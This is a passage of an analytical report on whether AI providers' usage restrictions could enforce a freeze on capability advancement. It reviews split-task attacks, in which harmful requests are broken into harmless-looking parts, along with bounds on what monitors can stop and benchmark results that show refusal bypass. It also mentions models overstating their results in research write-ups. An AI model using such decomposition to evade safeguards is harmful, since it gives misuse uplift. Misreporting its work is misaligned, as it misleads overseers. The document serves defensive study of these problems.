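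The games are also a narrow test. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that a model with a perfect score has general intelligence. Software tuned to games can exploit the quick, reliable response that follows every move. Research projects and business negotiations do not provide such feedback, so a good score on the games is weak evidence of ability in either. These gains are best seen as making a model's existing abilities usable on longer tasks. Even that may be enough to undermine a freeze, because research consists of long tasks.

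### Models that improve training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in May 2025, shows how better software around a frozen model can aid research on the next one. It uses existing Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the versions that score best. One of its results sped up a basic operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. Another improved how Google assigns jobs to its computers and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

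A 1% saving is small, and it would take about 110 of them in succession to match one year of progress at the rate MIRI's drafters cite. But the case shows that models can make training their successors cheaper while their own weights stay fixed, and Google put the result to use.

Smaller projects followed, including "autoresearch", which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published in 2026. It is a small training program that an AI agent edits by itself. The agent changes the code, trains a small language model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model improves and starts again. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes Karpathy's verdict that the adjustments were not ground-breaking research "(yet)" but were all "real". They included new values for the constants in a standard training algorithm and changes to the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off a run's random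 choices. Any gain from a new seed is probably luck, so an agent that keeps whatever raises the score will keep some worthless changes along with the good ones.

These experiments are tiny. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100 chip, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, five minutes of training come to

$$300 \times 4\times10^{14} = 1.2\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

More than 80,000 of these experiments would fit into the 10²² FLOP that MIRI's drafts leave unsupervised, and that allowance applies to each model, not to each year's work. A limit on training would therefore not stop this sort of research. Only the drafts' article on research would, and only if someone noticed the work.

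### Invention and speed

Having a new idea is harder than tuning a program, and models have done worse at it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave models a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent one.

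In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used human judges instead of a score. They gave agents two research questions that other scientists had investigated in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those scientists rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that results on the usual benchmarks look much better because those benchmarks use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify.

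The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reached a very different conclusion in November. It sharply shortened the group's forecasts, and everyone who wrote it now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

These findings can be reconciled because they measure different things. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent can complete a whole piece of research alone, while the AI Futures Project estimated how much faster people work with AI help. Suppose that programming takes up 60% of a research project and that a model makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast, even though the model contributed no ideas. Something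 like this seems to have happened. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that most of the people Clark meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems.

The evidence also varies in quality and age. Epoch AI ran a controlled test, but newer models had overtaken the ones it tested by the time of the forecast. An estimate for one laboratory can include its latest unreleased models, but is much harder for outsiders to check. Ho and Whitfill argued in an article for Epoch AI that the larger debate over how far AI researchers alone could accelerate progress rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they called for experiments. The new experiments help, but they cover only two research questions and one training method.

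For a usage restriction, the speed of people with help is the more important quantity. The adversary in this case is a company with its own researchers. They can supply the idea, check an overstated write-up and throw away the lucky seeds, so the weaknesses that Epoch AI found would cost them time but not defeat them. Even a model that only writes code can give such people a lot of uplift. (Most of them would have some other coding model too, which reduces the uplift from any one provider's.)

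Models may soon gain the research judgement they still lack. According to OpenAI's article on the puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that found 15% of the gain, had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Mathematical proofs can be verified step by step, but research on training relies on expensive experiments with noisy results, so choosing the right experiment is a large part of the skill. In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz notes that it leads on TasteVal, a benchmark for this kind of judgement, and doubts that "research taste" will hold AI back. He adds that the benchmark has serious critics and that the model may have been exposed to some of the material before.

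Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model with "High" capability for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches that level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher who says a subscription costs $20 a month. If a freeze had begun on the day Astra was released, Astra would have been among the permitted models.

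### Findings that wait for a training run

Research into training methods is of little use to someone who isn't allowed to train models. A limit on training computation therefore delays the effects of this research rather than forbidding the research itself, and findings can accumulate while the limit is in place.

If people kept finding better methods during a two-year freeze at the rate MIRI's drafters cite, a factor of three per year, a given amount of computation would achieve at the end what nine times as much achieved before. If the supply of chips also doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, there would be 16 times as much hardware. The first large training run after the freeze could then use 9 × 16 = 144 times as much effective computation as the last one before it. A fully successful ban on research would leave only the factor of 16 from hardware. Even during the 90-day wait at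 the upper end of Amodei's proposal, methods would improve by about 31% at the same rate, provided that research with older models continued at full speed.

That factor of nine is probably too high. Researchers under a freeze could test their ideas only on small models, and many methods behave differently on large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined the estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their small-scale experiments, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. Much of the remainder came from methods whose advantage grows with model size, so researchers who can run only small experiments would tend to underrate the most valuable ideas. After a freeze, a developer would have many promising methods but would still need months of large experiments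 to find out which ones work.

The accumulated methods are more dangerous if someone evades the limit while it is still in force. In the earlier example of a facility with 10,000 chips, the unexplained chip-hours came to 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a month, well under the limit for new models. With methods nine times as efficient, the same missing hours would be equivalent to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and could produce a model beyond what the limit was meant to allow. Inspectors would have to account for chip-hours more precisely every year to keep the same level of protection. MIRI's whitelist of training techniques would help at a declared facility, but not against a secret run, because nobody would submit its code for approval.

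Improvements to the software around a frozen model avoid this delay. The model's owner can use each improvement as soon as it is finished, including to look for the next one. A freeze on training might draw more talent into this work, since better software would be the only legal way left to make a better product.

### The overlap with ordinary technical work

A provider's ability to stop its customers from doing AI research depends on how different that research looks from their other work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, describes AI research as making complex software more efficient, designing and testing experiments on training, and building interfaces for using models. The essay assumes that much of this work is software engineering. The cases above support that assumption. For instance, AlphaEvolve's improved job scheduling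 benefits whatever Google runs on its computers, from video search to the training of Gemini.

Several of the activities have close relatives in other trades:

| Activity | Ordinary use | Use in AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program on graphics chips | Weather simulation, film effects | Cheaper training |
| Cleaning text and removing duplicates | Library catalogues, legal archives | Preparing training data |
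| Writing test questions and marking schemes | Schools, software testing | Measuring a new model |
| Comparing the results of many trials | Medicine, agriculture | Choosing training methods |
| Sharing out jobs among many computers | Banks, physics laboratories | Running large experiments |
| Training a small model | Spam filters, crop forecasts | Trying out a new idea |

Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks in six categories and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Epoch AI made the list to track and predict automation, and calls it a first attempt. A regulator could use such a list to define what a ban covers. Enforcing the ban would be harder, because the regulator could not tell from a task's name who wants it done or why.

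A provider can infer from some requests that a customer may be developing AI, because certain work has few other uses, such as designing the training of a very large language model or repairing software that coordinates thousands of AI chips. A filter can recognise these subjects when the customer's material mentions them. The provider may also know that the account belongs to an AI company, and can see when it sends far more requests than a student or small business would. Together these clues could justify a closer look at the account.

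The provider cannot see how an answer is used. A small training experiment may be coursework, a biologist's project or a trial for a much larger effort, and the person running it may not have decided yet. Its size is also an unreliable clue, since Karpathy's agent uses training runs of only five minutes each. Any filter strict enough to catch most of these trials would also block the biologist, as critics of Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 feared.

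### Existing rules on AI development

Providers have for years restricted the use of their models to develop other AI, mostly to protect their business. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, banned the use of the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Once the weights were public, Meta could not see who was breaking this rule, and its main remedy was to go to court. Meta dropped the ban a year later with Llama 3.1 and instead asked developers to put "Llama" in the name of any model they improved this way.

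These contract terms depend on what the customer does with the output. The provider does not have to recognise AI research, and it can enforce the terms later, when a rival's product appears or when its records show large-scale copying of a model. A freeze would have to work earlier and would apply to people who never release a product. Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 came closer to what a freeze would need, because it acted on the request.

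OpenAI has so far treated self-improvement mainly as a security problem. Its 2025 framework requires strong protection against theft for a model with High self-improvement capability. It doesn't require safeguards against misuse like those for biology, where OpenAI tries to stop customers from getting certain kinds of help. Government rules have also focused elsewhere. American export controls cover advanced chips, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of large models, but neither prohibits an ordinary customer from using a finished model for AI research.

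Usage restrictions may be easiest to enforce on a developer's own staff, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models help with their successors. A company knows which team an employee belongs to and what the project is for, and an auditor can ask to see the plans, the budget and the code that went into the next training run. With an outside user, a provider has to guess the purpose of the work from the requests.

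## What can be proved about split tasks

Database researchers studied split tasks long before large language models existed. A statistics office that wants to publish totals without revealing anyone's own data may answer questions about groups and refuse questions about individuals. But a user can ask two permitted questions, one for a department's total salary bill and one for the same total without a particular employee, and subtract to get that employee's salary.

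### When a refusal gives the answer away

The office can put an auditor between the users and the data. This is a program that records every question and answer, and refuses a new question if the answer would reveal a secret when combined with earlier ones. Its job is harder than it sounds, partly because the danger depends on what the user already knows. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of four secret numbers and three published sums:

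$$x + y + w = 1,\qquad y + z = 1,\qquad x + z = 1.$$

Many combinations fit if the numbers can take any value, but if the user knows that each number is either 0 or 1, the only combination that fits is *x* = *y* = 0 and *w* = *z* = 1.

Refusals can also reveal secrets. In an example that Shmatikov takes from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, a user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses because the answer would reveal a secret. If the largest number were 8, the user still wouldn't know which of the three it was. The answer would reveal a secret only if the largest number were 5, because then all three would have to be 5. So the user learns every number in the database from the refusal.

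A refusal can also reveal secret numbers when combined with a later answer. Suppose the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and an auditor is meant to stop users from locating any of them to within 1. If it refuses to give the sum of the first two, users can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. Because the second number can't be close to 100, the first two must be near 0 and the third near 50.

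In *Simulatable auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) described an auditor that decides whether to answer a new question from that question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the new question's true answer. The user could do the same calculation, so a refusal reveals nothing new. They proved that this works for questions about the largest value in a group, if the aim is to stop users from learning any value exactly. It also works for sums, if the aim is to stop users from becoming much more certain about any value. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* later proposed a mechanism for mixtures of sums, maxima and other questions.

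In return, the auditor has to refuse more often. After giving the sum of 15, it must always refuse to name the largest of the three numbers, because it can't rule out three fives without looking at them. That case hardly ever occurs, but it keeps users from getting a harmless answer when the numbers are, for example, 1, 4 and 10.

The amount of computation required can be a further obstacle. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2007) studied how to check a whole batch of answered database queries for forbidden information. They found a fast method for one definition of a suspicious batch, but proved that checking under a more desirable definition is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the batch grows. In *Auditing SQL Queries* (2008), they compared several definitions by how reliably each detects a leak and how much computation it requires.

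An AI provider has a harder problem than a database auditor. The auditor knows exactly which facts it protects and can in principle work out what follows from any set of answers. If users might be sharing answers, it can treat them all as one person, though it will then refuse more queries. A provider that forbids AI research has no list of the discoveries it wants to prevent. If it treated its millions of customers as one person, their combined requests would seem to include every part of almost any project.

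### Leakage through permitted answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, applied this way of thinking to language models. Most safety tests ask whether somebody can make a model produce a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues ask how much a person learns about a forbidden question from answers that are all permitted. They measure this by the person's confidence in the correct answer before and after using the model:

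$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}}\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02. The formula gives more weight to the first case because somebody who is 0.9% sure of an answer can't do much with it.

Suppose a provider could guarantee that the expected leakage from the answer to any one question is at most *ε*. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the leakage from *k* answers is then at most *kε* plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. That term is zero in simple cases, such as when the model always gives the same answer to the same question. A safeguard that checks each conversation alone must therefore set a much lower limit for each answer than for the total. To keep the total below 0.1 over five questions, it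 must keep each answer below 0.02.

A provider can meet such a limit by refusing at random. It calculates how much the model's most revealing possible answer would leak, then returns real answers rarely enough to bring the average down to *ε*. If the most revealing answer leaks 0.5 and the limit is 0.02, the model may answer only 0.02/0.5 = 4% of the time and must otherwise return an empty reply. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the model's usefulness falls in the same proportion, so wherever the safeguard applies, an honest user gets a real answer to about one query in 25.

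Even this guarantee covers only a fixed number of questions. Someone who asks the most revealing question five times has an 18% chance of getting a real answer, and the expected leakage is 0.09, which is within the limit. After a hundred attempts, the chance is 98%. The provider must therefore know how many questions one person will ask in total, including through other accounts.

Random refusal is a crude method, and a cleverer one might lose less. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method that keeps leakage below *ε*. The amount an honest user can learn about a question is at most *ε* plus two other quantities:

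- how uncertain the user's question would remain for somebody who already knew the answer to the forbidden one;
- how much the reply teaches an adversary about permissible conclusions.

Knowing how to make a nerve agent does not help answer an astronomer's questions, so the first quantity is large and the limit has little effect. A toxicologist's question may be almost the same as the forbidden one. Both quantities can then be close to zero, and the toxicologist can learn little more than the adversary. Fable 5's remaining blocks on virology and toxicology fit this pattern.

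Organisations used to protect privacy by removing names from their data before publishing it, until researchers showed that unusual combinations of other details could still identify people. Differential privacy, a later approach, adds a controlled amount of random noise so that no single person's data makes much difference to the published result. Glukhov and colleagues hope for a similar change in AI safety. However, noise would probably reduce the usefulness of language models more than that of published statistics, because a small error can stop a computer program from running, while a slightly wrong average is still useful.

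Applying the theory requires a list of forbidden questions and answers, an estimate of what adversaries already believe, and a search for the most revealing set of questions. Experts could draw up such a list for nerve agents. For a ban on capability advancement, though, the forbidden answer might be a training method that nobody has found yet, and nobody can measure how much closer a reply brings a user to it. The theorems show that increasing safety reduces usefulness, but a regulator can't use them to decide where to set *ε* for a freeze.

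### What the training data already contain

Liao and colleagues prove a result about the model itself. An adversary asks *k* permitted questions and combines the answers by some fixed method. Their bound is

$$\left|R_n - R^*\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\,\Delta_n}{2}}.$$

Here *R*ₙ, which Liao and colleagues call the composed risk, is the probability that the combined answers of model *n* amount to something forbidden. *R*\* is the same probability for an imaginary model that has learned perfectly which answers the training data imply for each permitted question. The excess loss Δₙ measures how much worse the real model is than the imaginary one at predicting those answers, averaged over the permitted questions.

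With five questions and an excess loss of 0.02, the right-hand side is √(5 × 0.02/2) = √0.05, or about 0.22. If the perfectly trained model would produce something forbidden 60% of the time, the real model must do so between 38% and 82% of the time. If the perfectly trained model would do so 10% of the time, the bound guarantees only that the real model does so at most 32% of the time.

The proof has three steps. First, excess loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Second, for independent answers these divergences add up to *k*Δₙ, and combining the answers can't increase the total. Third, Pinsker's inequality uses this total to limit how much the probability of any outcome, including a forbidden one, can differ between the two distributions.

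Liao and colleagues stress that the result is conditional. It does not show that bigger models are always more dangerous, or that a model can assemble something whose ingredients were missing from its training data. If the training data do contain the ingredients, a model that learns the data better must come closer to the risk they imply. A model that started above that level would become safer as it improved. (In their own experiments, larger models from the same family often gave more help with split tasks.)

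The strength of the bound is also easy to overestimate, because Δₙ measures excess loss over a whole answer, while developers usually report loss per token. An excess of 0.02 per token over a 200-token answer comes to 4, and the bound for five such answers is √10, or about 3.2. Since no two probabilities can differ by more than 1, a bound of 3.2 rules out nothing. For five questions, the excess loss per answer must be below 0.4 before the theorem rules anything out. The theorem is useful for explaining why better prediction can bring more composed risk, but nobody should use it to forecast the risk of a particular model.

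For a frozen model, Δₙ stays the same on a fixed set of questions, but the composed risk can still change because *R*\* depends on how the answers are combined. Better orchestration can raise *R*\*. Liao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the risk that does not require knowing *R*\*. If testers measure how likely the combined system is to produce one particular forbidden result, the overall risk is at least that high.

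### A defender who sees everything except who shares

To find out whether a sufficiently intelligent monitor could solve the problem, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender. It remembers every request the service has received, knows which requests the service can link to each other, and has unlimited computing power. It can also look up, without error, which part of which forbidden task any request would supply. These abilities remove the difficulty with calculation that Motwani and colleagues found, as well as every problem with understanding language. No real monitor working from the same records can do better, because the ideal defender could copy its decisions.

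The only fact the ideal defender lacks is who receives the answers. In the robot example with three accounts, the accounts could all belong to the builder or to three strangers. The requests, their order and the account details would be the same in either case.

Sun and colleagues prove that the defender must then behave the same way in both worlds. It receives the same first request, so it makes the same first decision (assuming the same coin toss in both worlds if the decision involves chance). Its records are therefore still identical when the second request arrives, so its second decision is also the same in both worlds, and likewise its third. If it lets all three requests through, the builder gets a robot in one world and nobody gets one in the other. Blocking every request would prevent the robot, but the defender still could not distinguish the two worlds.

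Further analysis of the same records doesn't help. The service could have another model summarise the requests, inspect the draft answers, compute suspicion scores or keep training its monitor on the traffic. Sun and colleagues prove that any signal computed this way from the records looks the same in both worlds. Better analysis can reveal a request's technical purpose, such as calculating torque, but not where the answer goes.

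### The price of stopping one task

The defender can't identify the adversary, so it has to decide how many ordinary users to refuse. Suppose a forbidden task has three necessary parts. The adversary sends one request for each part, and ordinary users send 10 benign requests for the first part, 20 for the second and 50 for the third. The defender can't tell the adversary's request for a part from the benign ones, and the adversary gives up after one refusal.

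The defender can stop the task by withholding any one part. There are 11 requests for the first part, and each is equally likely to be the adversary's. Blocking one of them at random gives a 1 in 11 chance of stopping the task and a 10 in 11 chance of refusing an innocent user. However many requests the defender blocks, it refuses an average of ten innocent users for every adversary it stops. For the other parts the ratio is 20 or 50 to one, so blocking requests for the first part refuses the fewest innocent users for a given chance of stopping the task.

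To prevent the task with certainty, the defender blocks all 11 requests, which means ten wrongful blocks. For even odds, it tosses a coin and blocks all 11 if the coin lands heads, which costs five wrongful blocks on average. The general formula is

$$\text{success} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right),$$

where *B* is the expected number of wrongful blocks and *D* is the number of matched benign requests for the rarest part, here 10. With several forbidden tasks, *D* is the sum of these smallest numbers. Sun and colleagues prove that no defender can do better under their assumptions, and that the coin-toss policy does exactly this well. They call the resulting line the one-attempt frontier.

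The defender in the example may wrongly block at most 1% of matched requests, or 0.8 of the 80 benign requests on average. The adversary then succeeds 92% of the time.

If there are several tasks, the defender should use a single coin toss for all of them. With two tasks, separate tosses would raise the success rate of an adversary who needs just one of them from one half to three quarters, because both tasks would fail only a quarter of the time instead of half. The expected number of wrongful blocks is the same either way.

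The number of legitimate requests a provider must refuse to stop a forbidden task depends only on the task's rarest part. If some step necessary for banned AI development has almost no other use, such as repairing the software that coordinates training on thousands of chips, the provider can refuse that step to everyone while turning away few legitimate users. If every step looks like ordinary programming, *D* could run into the millions. The provider also refuses fewer legitimate requests when several forbidden tasks need the same part, because blocking that part stops all of them. In Sun and colleagues' collection of 91 tasks, the ideal defender had to refuse 17.5% of matched benign requests to stop every task when no tasks shared parts, and 13.4% when they shared 80% of their parts.

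These figures assume that the defender knows in advance which part will be the rarest, but a real service has to decide as requests arrive. On a smaller set of tasks, a monitor that knew the parts perfectly but could not see future requests had to refuse 22.4% of matched requests to stop every task, while one that had seen the whole record had to refuse 17.1%.

### Recognisable users and repeated attempts

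The defender does much better if it can recognise honest users. Suppose all ten benign requests for the rarest part come from one school with a long-standing account. The provider can then refuse each account's first request for that part. This stops the task if the adversary uses a new account, and it blocks only the first of the school's requests. If the ten requests came from ten new customers instead, the rule would block all of them.

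The advantage grows with the school's use of the service, because one refusal is 10% of ten requests but only 0.1% of a thousand. To stop every task in Sun and colleagues' collection, the ideal defender had to refuse 0.8% of matched benign requests when honest users came in stable, recognisable groups, which is within the 1% limit. It had to refuse 17.5% when every honest user was new.

Repeated attempts remove most of this advantage. To stop somebody who may try *R* times, the defender has to refuse all *R* attempts. Honest users try again too, and the defender can't treat them differently, so it uses up its allowance of wrongful blocks faster. Sun and colleagues prove that the adversary's lowest possible rate of success is then

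$$\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right\},$$

where *β* is the share of matched benign requests that the defender refuses, including repeats, and *d* is the share of honest users who want the rarest part. In the three-part example *d* is 10/80, or 0.125. With a limit of 1%, the adversary succeeds 92% of the time with one attempt, 96% with two and 98.4% with five. In the favourable case with recognisable groups, the adversary's success under the same limit rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

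Part of this rise occurs because the formula counts every refusal, so a student who asks the same question five times and is refused each time counts five times. Sun and colleagues show that if each such user counts only once, the formula no longer depends on the number of attempts, and the adversary's success in the three-part example stays at 92%. Counting this way seems fairer, since the student has lost only one answer.

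A more serious problem is that only the user learns from each decision. The user sees whether a request passed, but the provider never finds out whether a refusal stopped an adversary or a student, so it can't learn from its mistakes. A refusal also reveals how the filter behaves, much as a database's refusal could reveal its data. The solution that Kenthapadi and colleagues found for databases does not work here, because a user who could work out the provider's decisions in advance would also know what passes.

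Suppose each necessary part gets through on half of all attempts. With one attempt per part, an adversary who needs three parts succeeds 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. With five attempts per part, each part has a 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% chance of getting through, and the whole task succeeds 91% of the time. If every part has some chance of passing, more attempts can bring the probability of success as close to 100% as the adversary likes.

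A defender with no other evidence can stop a split task only by making sure that at least one necessary part never gets through. In the example, that means refusing the rarest part to everyone who asks and accepting all ten wrongful blocks. A complete ban on one step can therefore withstand repeated attempts, unlike a filter that catches the step most of the time. Anyone enforcing a freeze through usage restrictions would need to find steps that AI developers can't avoid and that few other people need.

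### Which assumptions could fail

The proofs are sound under their assumptions, so the practical question is how closely those assumptions describe real services.

Sun and colleagues assume that requests for the same part are interchangeable, and in their tests they ensure this by assigning the adversary's role evenly among those requests. Real requests may differ more. An AI company's questions may reveal what it is working on, which helps the provider. But honest requests can also look more suspicious than the adversary's. An honest virologist has no reason to avoid naming a virus, while somebody hiding their purpose does, so a filter that looks for suspicious words may refuse the virologist more often. In principle an ideal defender could exploit that difference too, but a provider is unlikely to block requests because they lack suspicious words.

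The theory assumes that new identities are free. In practice they cost money, and a provider could raise the price with identity checks, so that an adversary could afford fewer attempts. As with account bans, this helps more against individuals than against the well-funded companies that a freeze would have to restrict.

The proofs assume that the provider has no evidence beyond its own record of requests, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in the provider's favour. When a model works as an agent on the provider's computers, the provider can often see what happens to the results. Payment details may connect two accounts, and an employee may report a secret project. Under a freeze, MIRI's whitelist of training techniques could also supply evidence. Sun and colleagues exclude such evidence from their proofs and recommend that providers look for it.

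In another respect, however, the theory overstates what a provider can do, because it assumes that the defender has a complete record. An adversary can use several competing services and run an open-weight model at home, so that no provider sees all the parts. Providers may also have to delete old conversations to protect their customers' privacy.

The ideal defender also has a catalogue of every forbidden task and knows which parts each one requires. This may be realistic for a few well-understood weapons. AI research has no such catalogue, and if one step is blocked, researchers can often reach a similar result by another route. Success in research is also a matter of degree. Someone who gets nine useful answers out of ten may still make progress, but under the theorems the task counts as prevented. These differences favour the adversary when the ban is on capability advancement.

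The theory assumes that every permitted answer is correct and that the adversary can fit the answers together, which is often untrue. When Sun and colleagues built their collection, they tried 491 split programming tasks with no defence in place, and only 262 worked from beginning to end. Such failures help the provider, although fewer will occur as models improve.

The theory also doesn't settle how much wrongful blocking is too much. Sun and colleagues measure it as a share of matched benign requests, and by that measure complete prevention requires a lot of wrongful blocking. The same blocking can look small as a share of all traffic. In one of their simulations, matched requests make up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. If nobody tried twice, a monitor with perfect knowledge of the parts could stop every task there by refusing about 0.016% of all harmless requests. Almost no customer would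 notice, but the people who need that kind of help would have about a quarter of their requests refused.

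## Experiments on how much splitting a task helps

The proofs about split tasks do not account for the mistakes that real models make, which an adversary who relies on their answers may not notice. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much splitting a task still helps the adversary in practice, usually with a weak unrestricted model acting as the adversary.

### What a valid test needs

A test of uplift has to leave room for a difference between the adversary's success rate with the guarded model (the one with safeguards) and the weak model's rate alone. Brown and colleagues therefore look for tasks that meet three conditions:

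- Weak models fail at them. Otherwise the adversary does not need the guarded model.
- Guarded models refuse them. Otherwise the adversary can simply ask.
- A capable model without safeguards can do them. Otherwise every method fails and the test measures nothing.

Older tests fall short of this. On HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, most weak models score above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks after a simple jailbreak. WMDP's multiple-choice questions cover knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing.

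### The first result, from 2024

Jones and colleagues were the first to show by experiment that people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone. In one test, the adversary wanted programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused and scored 0%, Llama 2 70B scored 2%, and the two together scored 43%. Llama scored 3% when it did every part of the split tasks, so the gain came from adding Claude.

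The uplift depended heavily on the choice of weak model. Mixtral 8x7B scored 25% alone and 31% with Claude's help, an uplift of 6 points instead of 41. GPT-4 judged whether the programs worked, because experts would have cost too much.

### Fifty questions in biology

Brown and colleagues built a test to meet their three conditions. They had GPT-4.1 turn WMDP questions into 4,800 harder and more harmful ones, and kept the 4,042 whose answers several capable models agreed on. Claude refused 1,227 of these. Removing the questions that weak models could answer left 50 in biology. They also made a separate set of 15 in cybersecurity.

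The 50 questions seem to measure knowledge of biology. Ten models ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on ordinary biology tests (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match). For WMDP's own biology questions, the correlation with ordinary tests was only 0.11.

The adversary was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that scored about as well as random guessing. It could send the guarded model up to twelve requests per question. The table shows the share of the biology questions answered correctly.

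| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The score on GPT-5 rose from 1.3% to 50.6%, but the uplift was about 25 points, because the weak model already scored near the 25% that a person would get by guessing among four options. GPT-5 started far below that level because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. With only 50 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 7 points. That is too small to explain a 25-point uplift, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

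For most of the older models, an ordinary jailbreak worked about as well as splitting. GPT-5 was the big exception, resisting jailbreaks much better. Splitting may therefore become more attractive as providers get better at stopping jailbreaks.

GPT-5's safeguards also partly worked against split tasks. The model answered only 48.3% of the parts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. A stateless filter or a model's own refusals can thus block many of the parts, but the adversary often got enough from the rest.

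The gains were smaller in cybersecurity, where the models refused far fewer questions in the first place. Fifteen questions are too few to support many other conclusions.

Both sets have two weaknesses. Choosing the right answer from four options is much easier than carrying out a project, where no options are given. The answer key also relies on agreement between models rather than experiments or expert review. If the models shared a mistake, an adversary would score higher by repeating it.

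### What the controls rule out

The adversary gained from splitting refused questions because it got information that the model would otherwise have withheld. Splitting also makes the guarded model do more computation, since it answers several questions instead of one, and extra computation often improves a model's answers. But this does not explain the gains. When Brown and colleagues tested splitting on WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 answers freely, it lowered the model's accuracy.

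In a second control, Qwen2.5-7B also answered the parts itself. It scored between 28% and 33%, little better than guessing, so the weak model could not have reached 50.6% by working more methodically.

The first control also suggests that a rule may be useful even if people can get around it. An adversary who has to split a task gets less out of the model than a permitted user who can ask directly. Lost context may be part of the reason, and it also hurt GPT-6 Astra's performance in the puzzle games. An AI company that had to spread its research over unconnected conversations might be held back in the same way, although puzzle games are a poor guide to how much.

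### Agents in a simulated workplace

Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether an agent would complete a harmful task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DeCompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated workplace with databases, chat, file storage and a code repository. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The split versions have six parts on average, and the agent starts each part with no memory of earlier conversations.

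Three guard models, small models trained to recognise harmful requests, judged each of the 1,522 parts on its own. On average they labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. A human who checked 150 parts agreed with them at least 94% of the time.

| Agent | Refused whole | Refused split | Completed whole | Completed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
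| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (open-weight) | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent refuses any part of it, so even at the highest rate in the table, agents refused very few individual parts. An agent with a 3% chance of refusing each of six parts would refuse at least one in about 17% of tasks.

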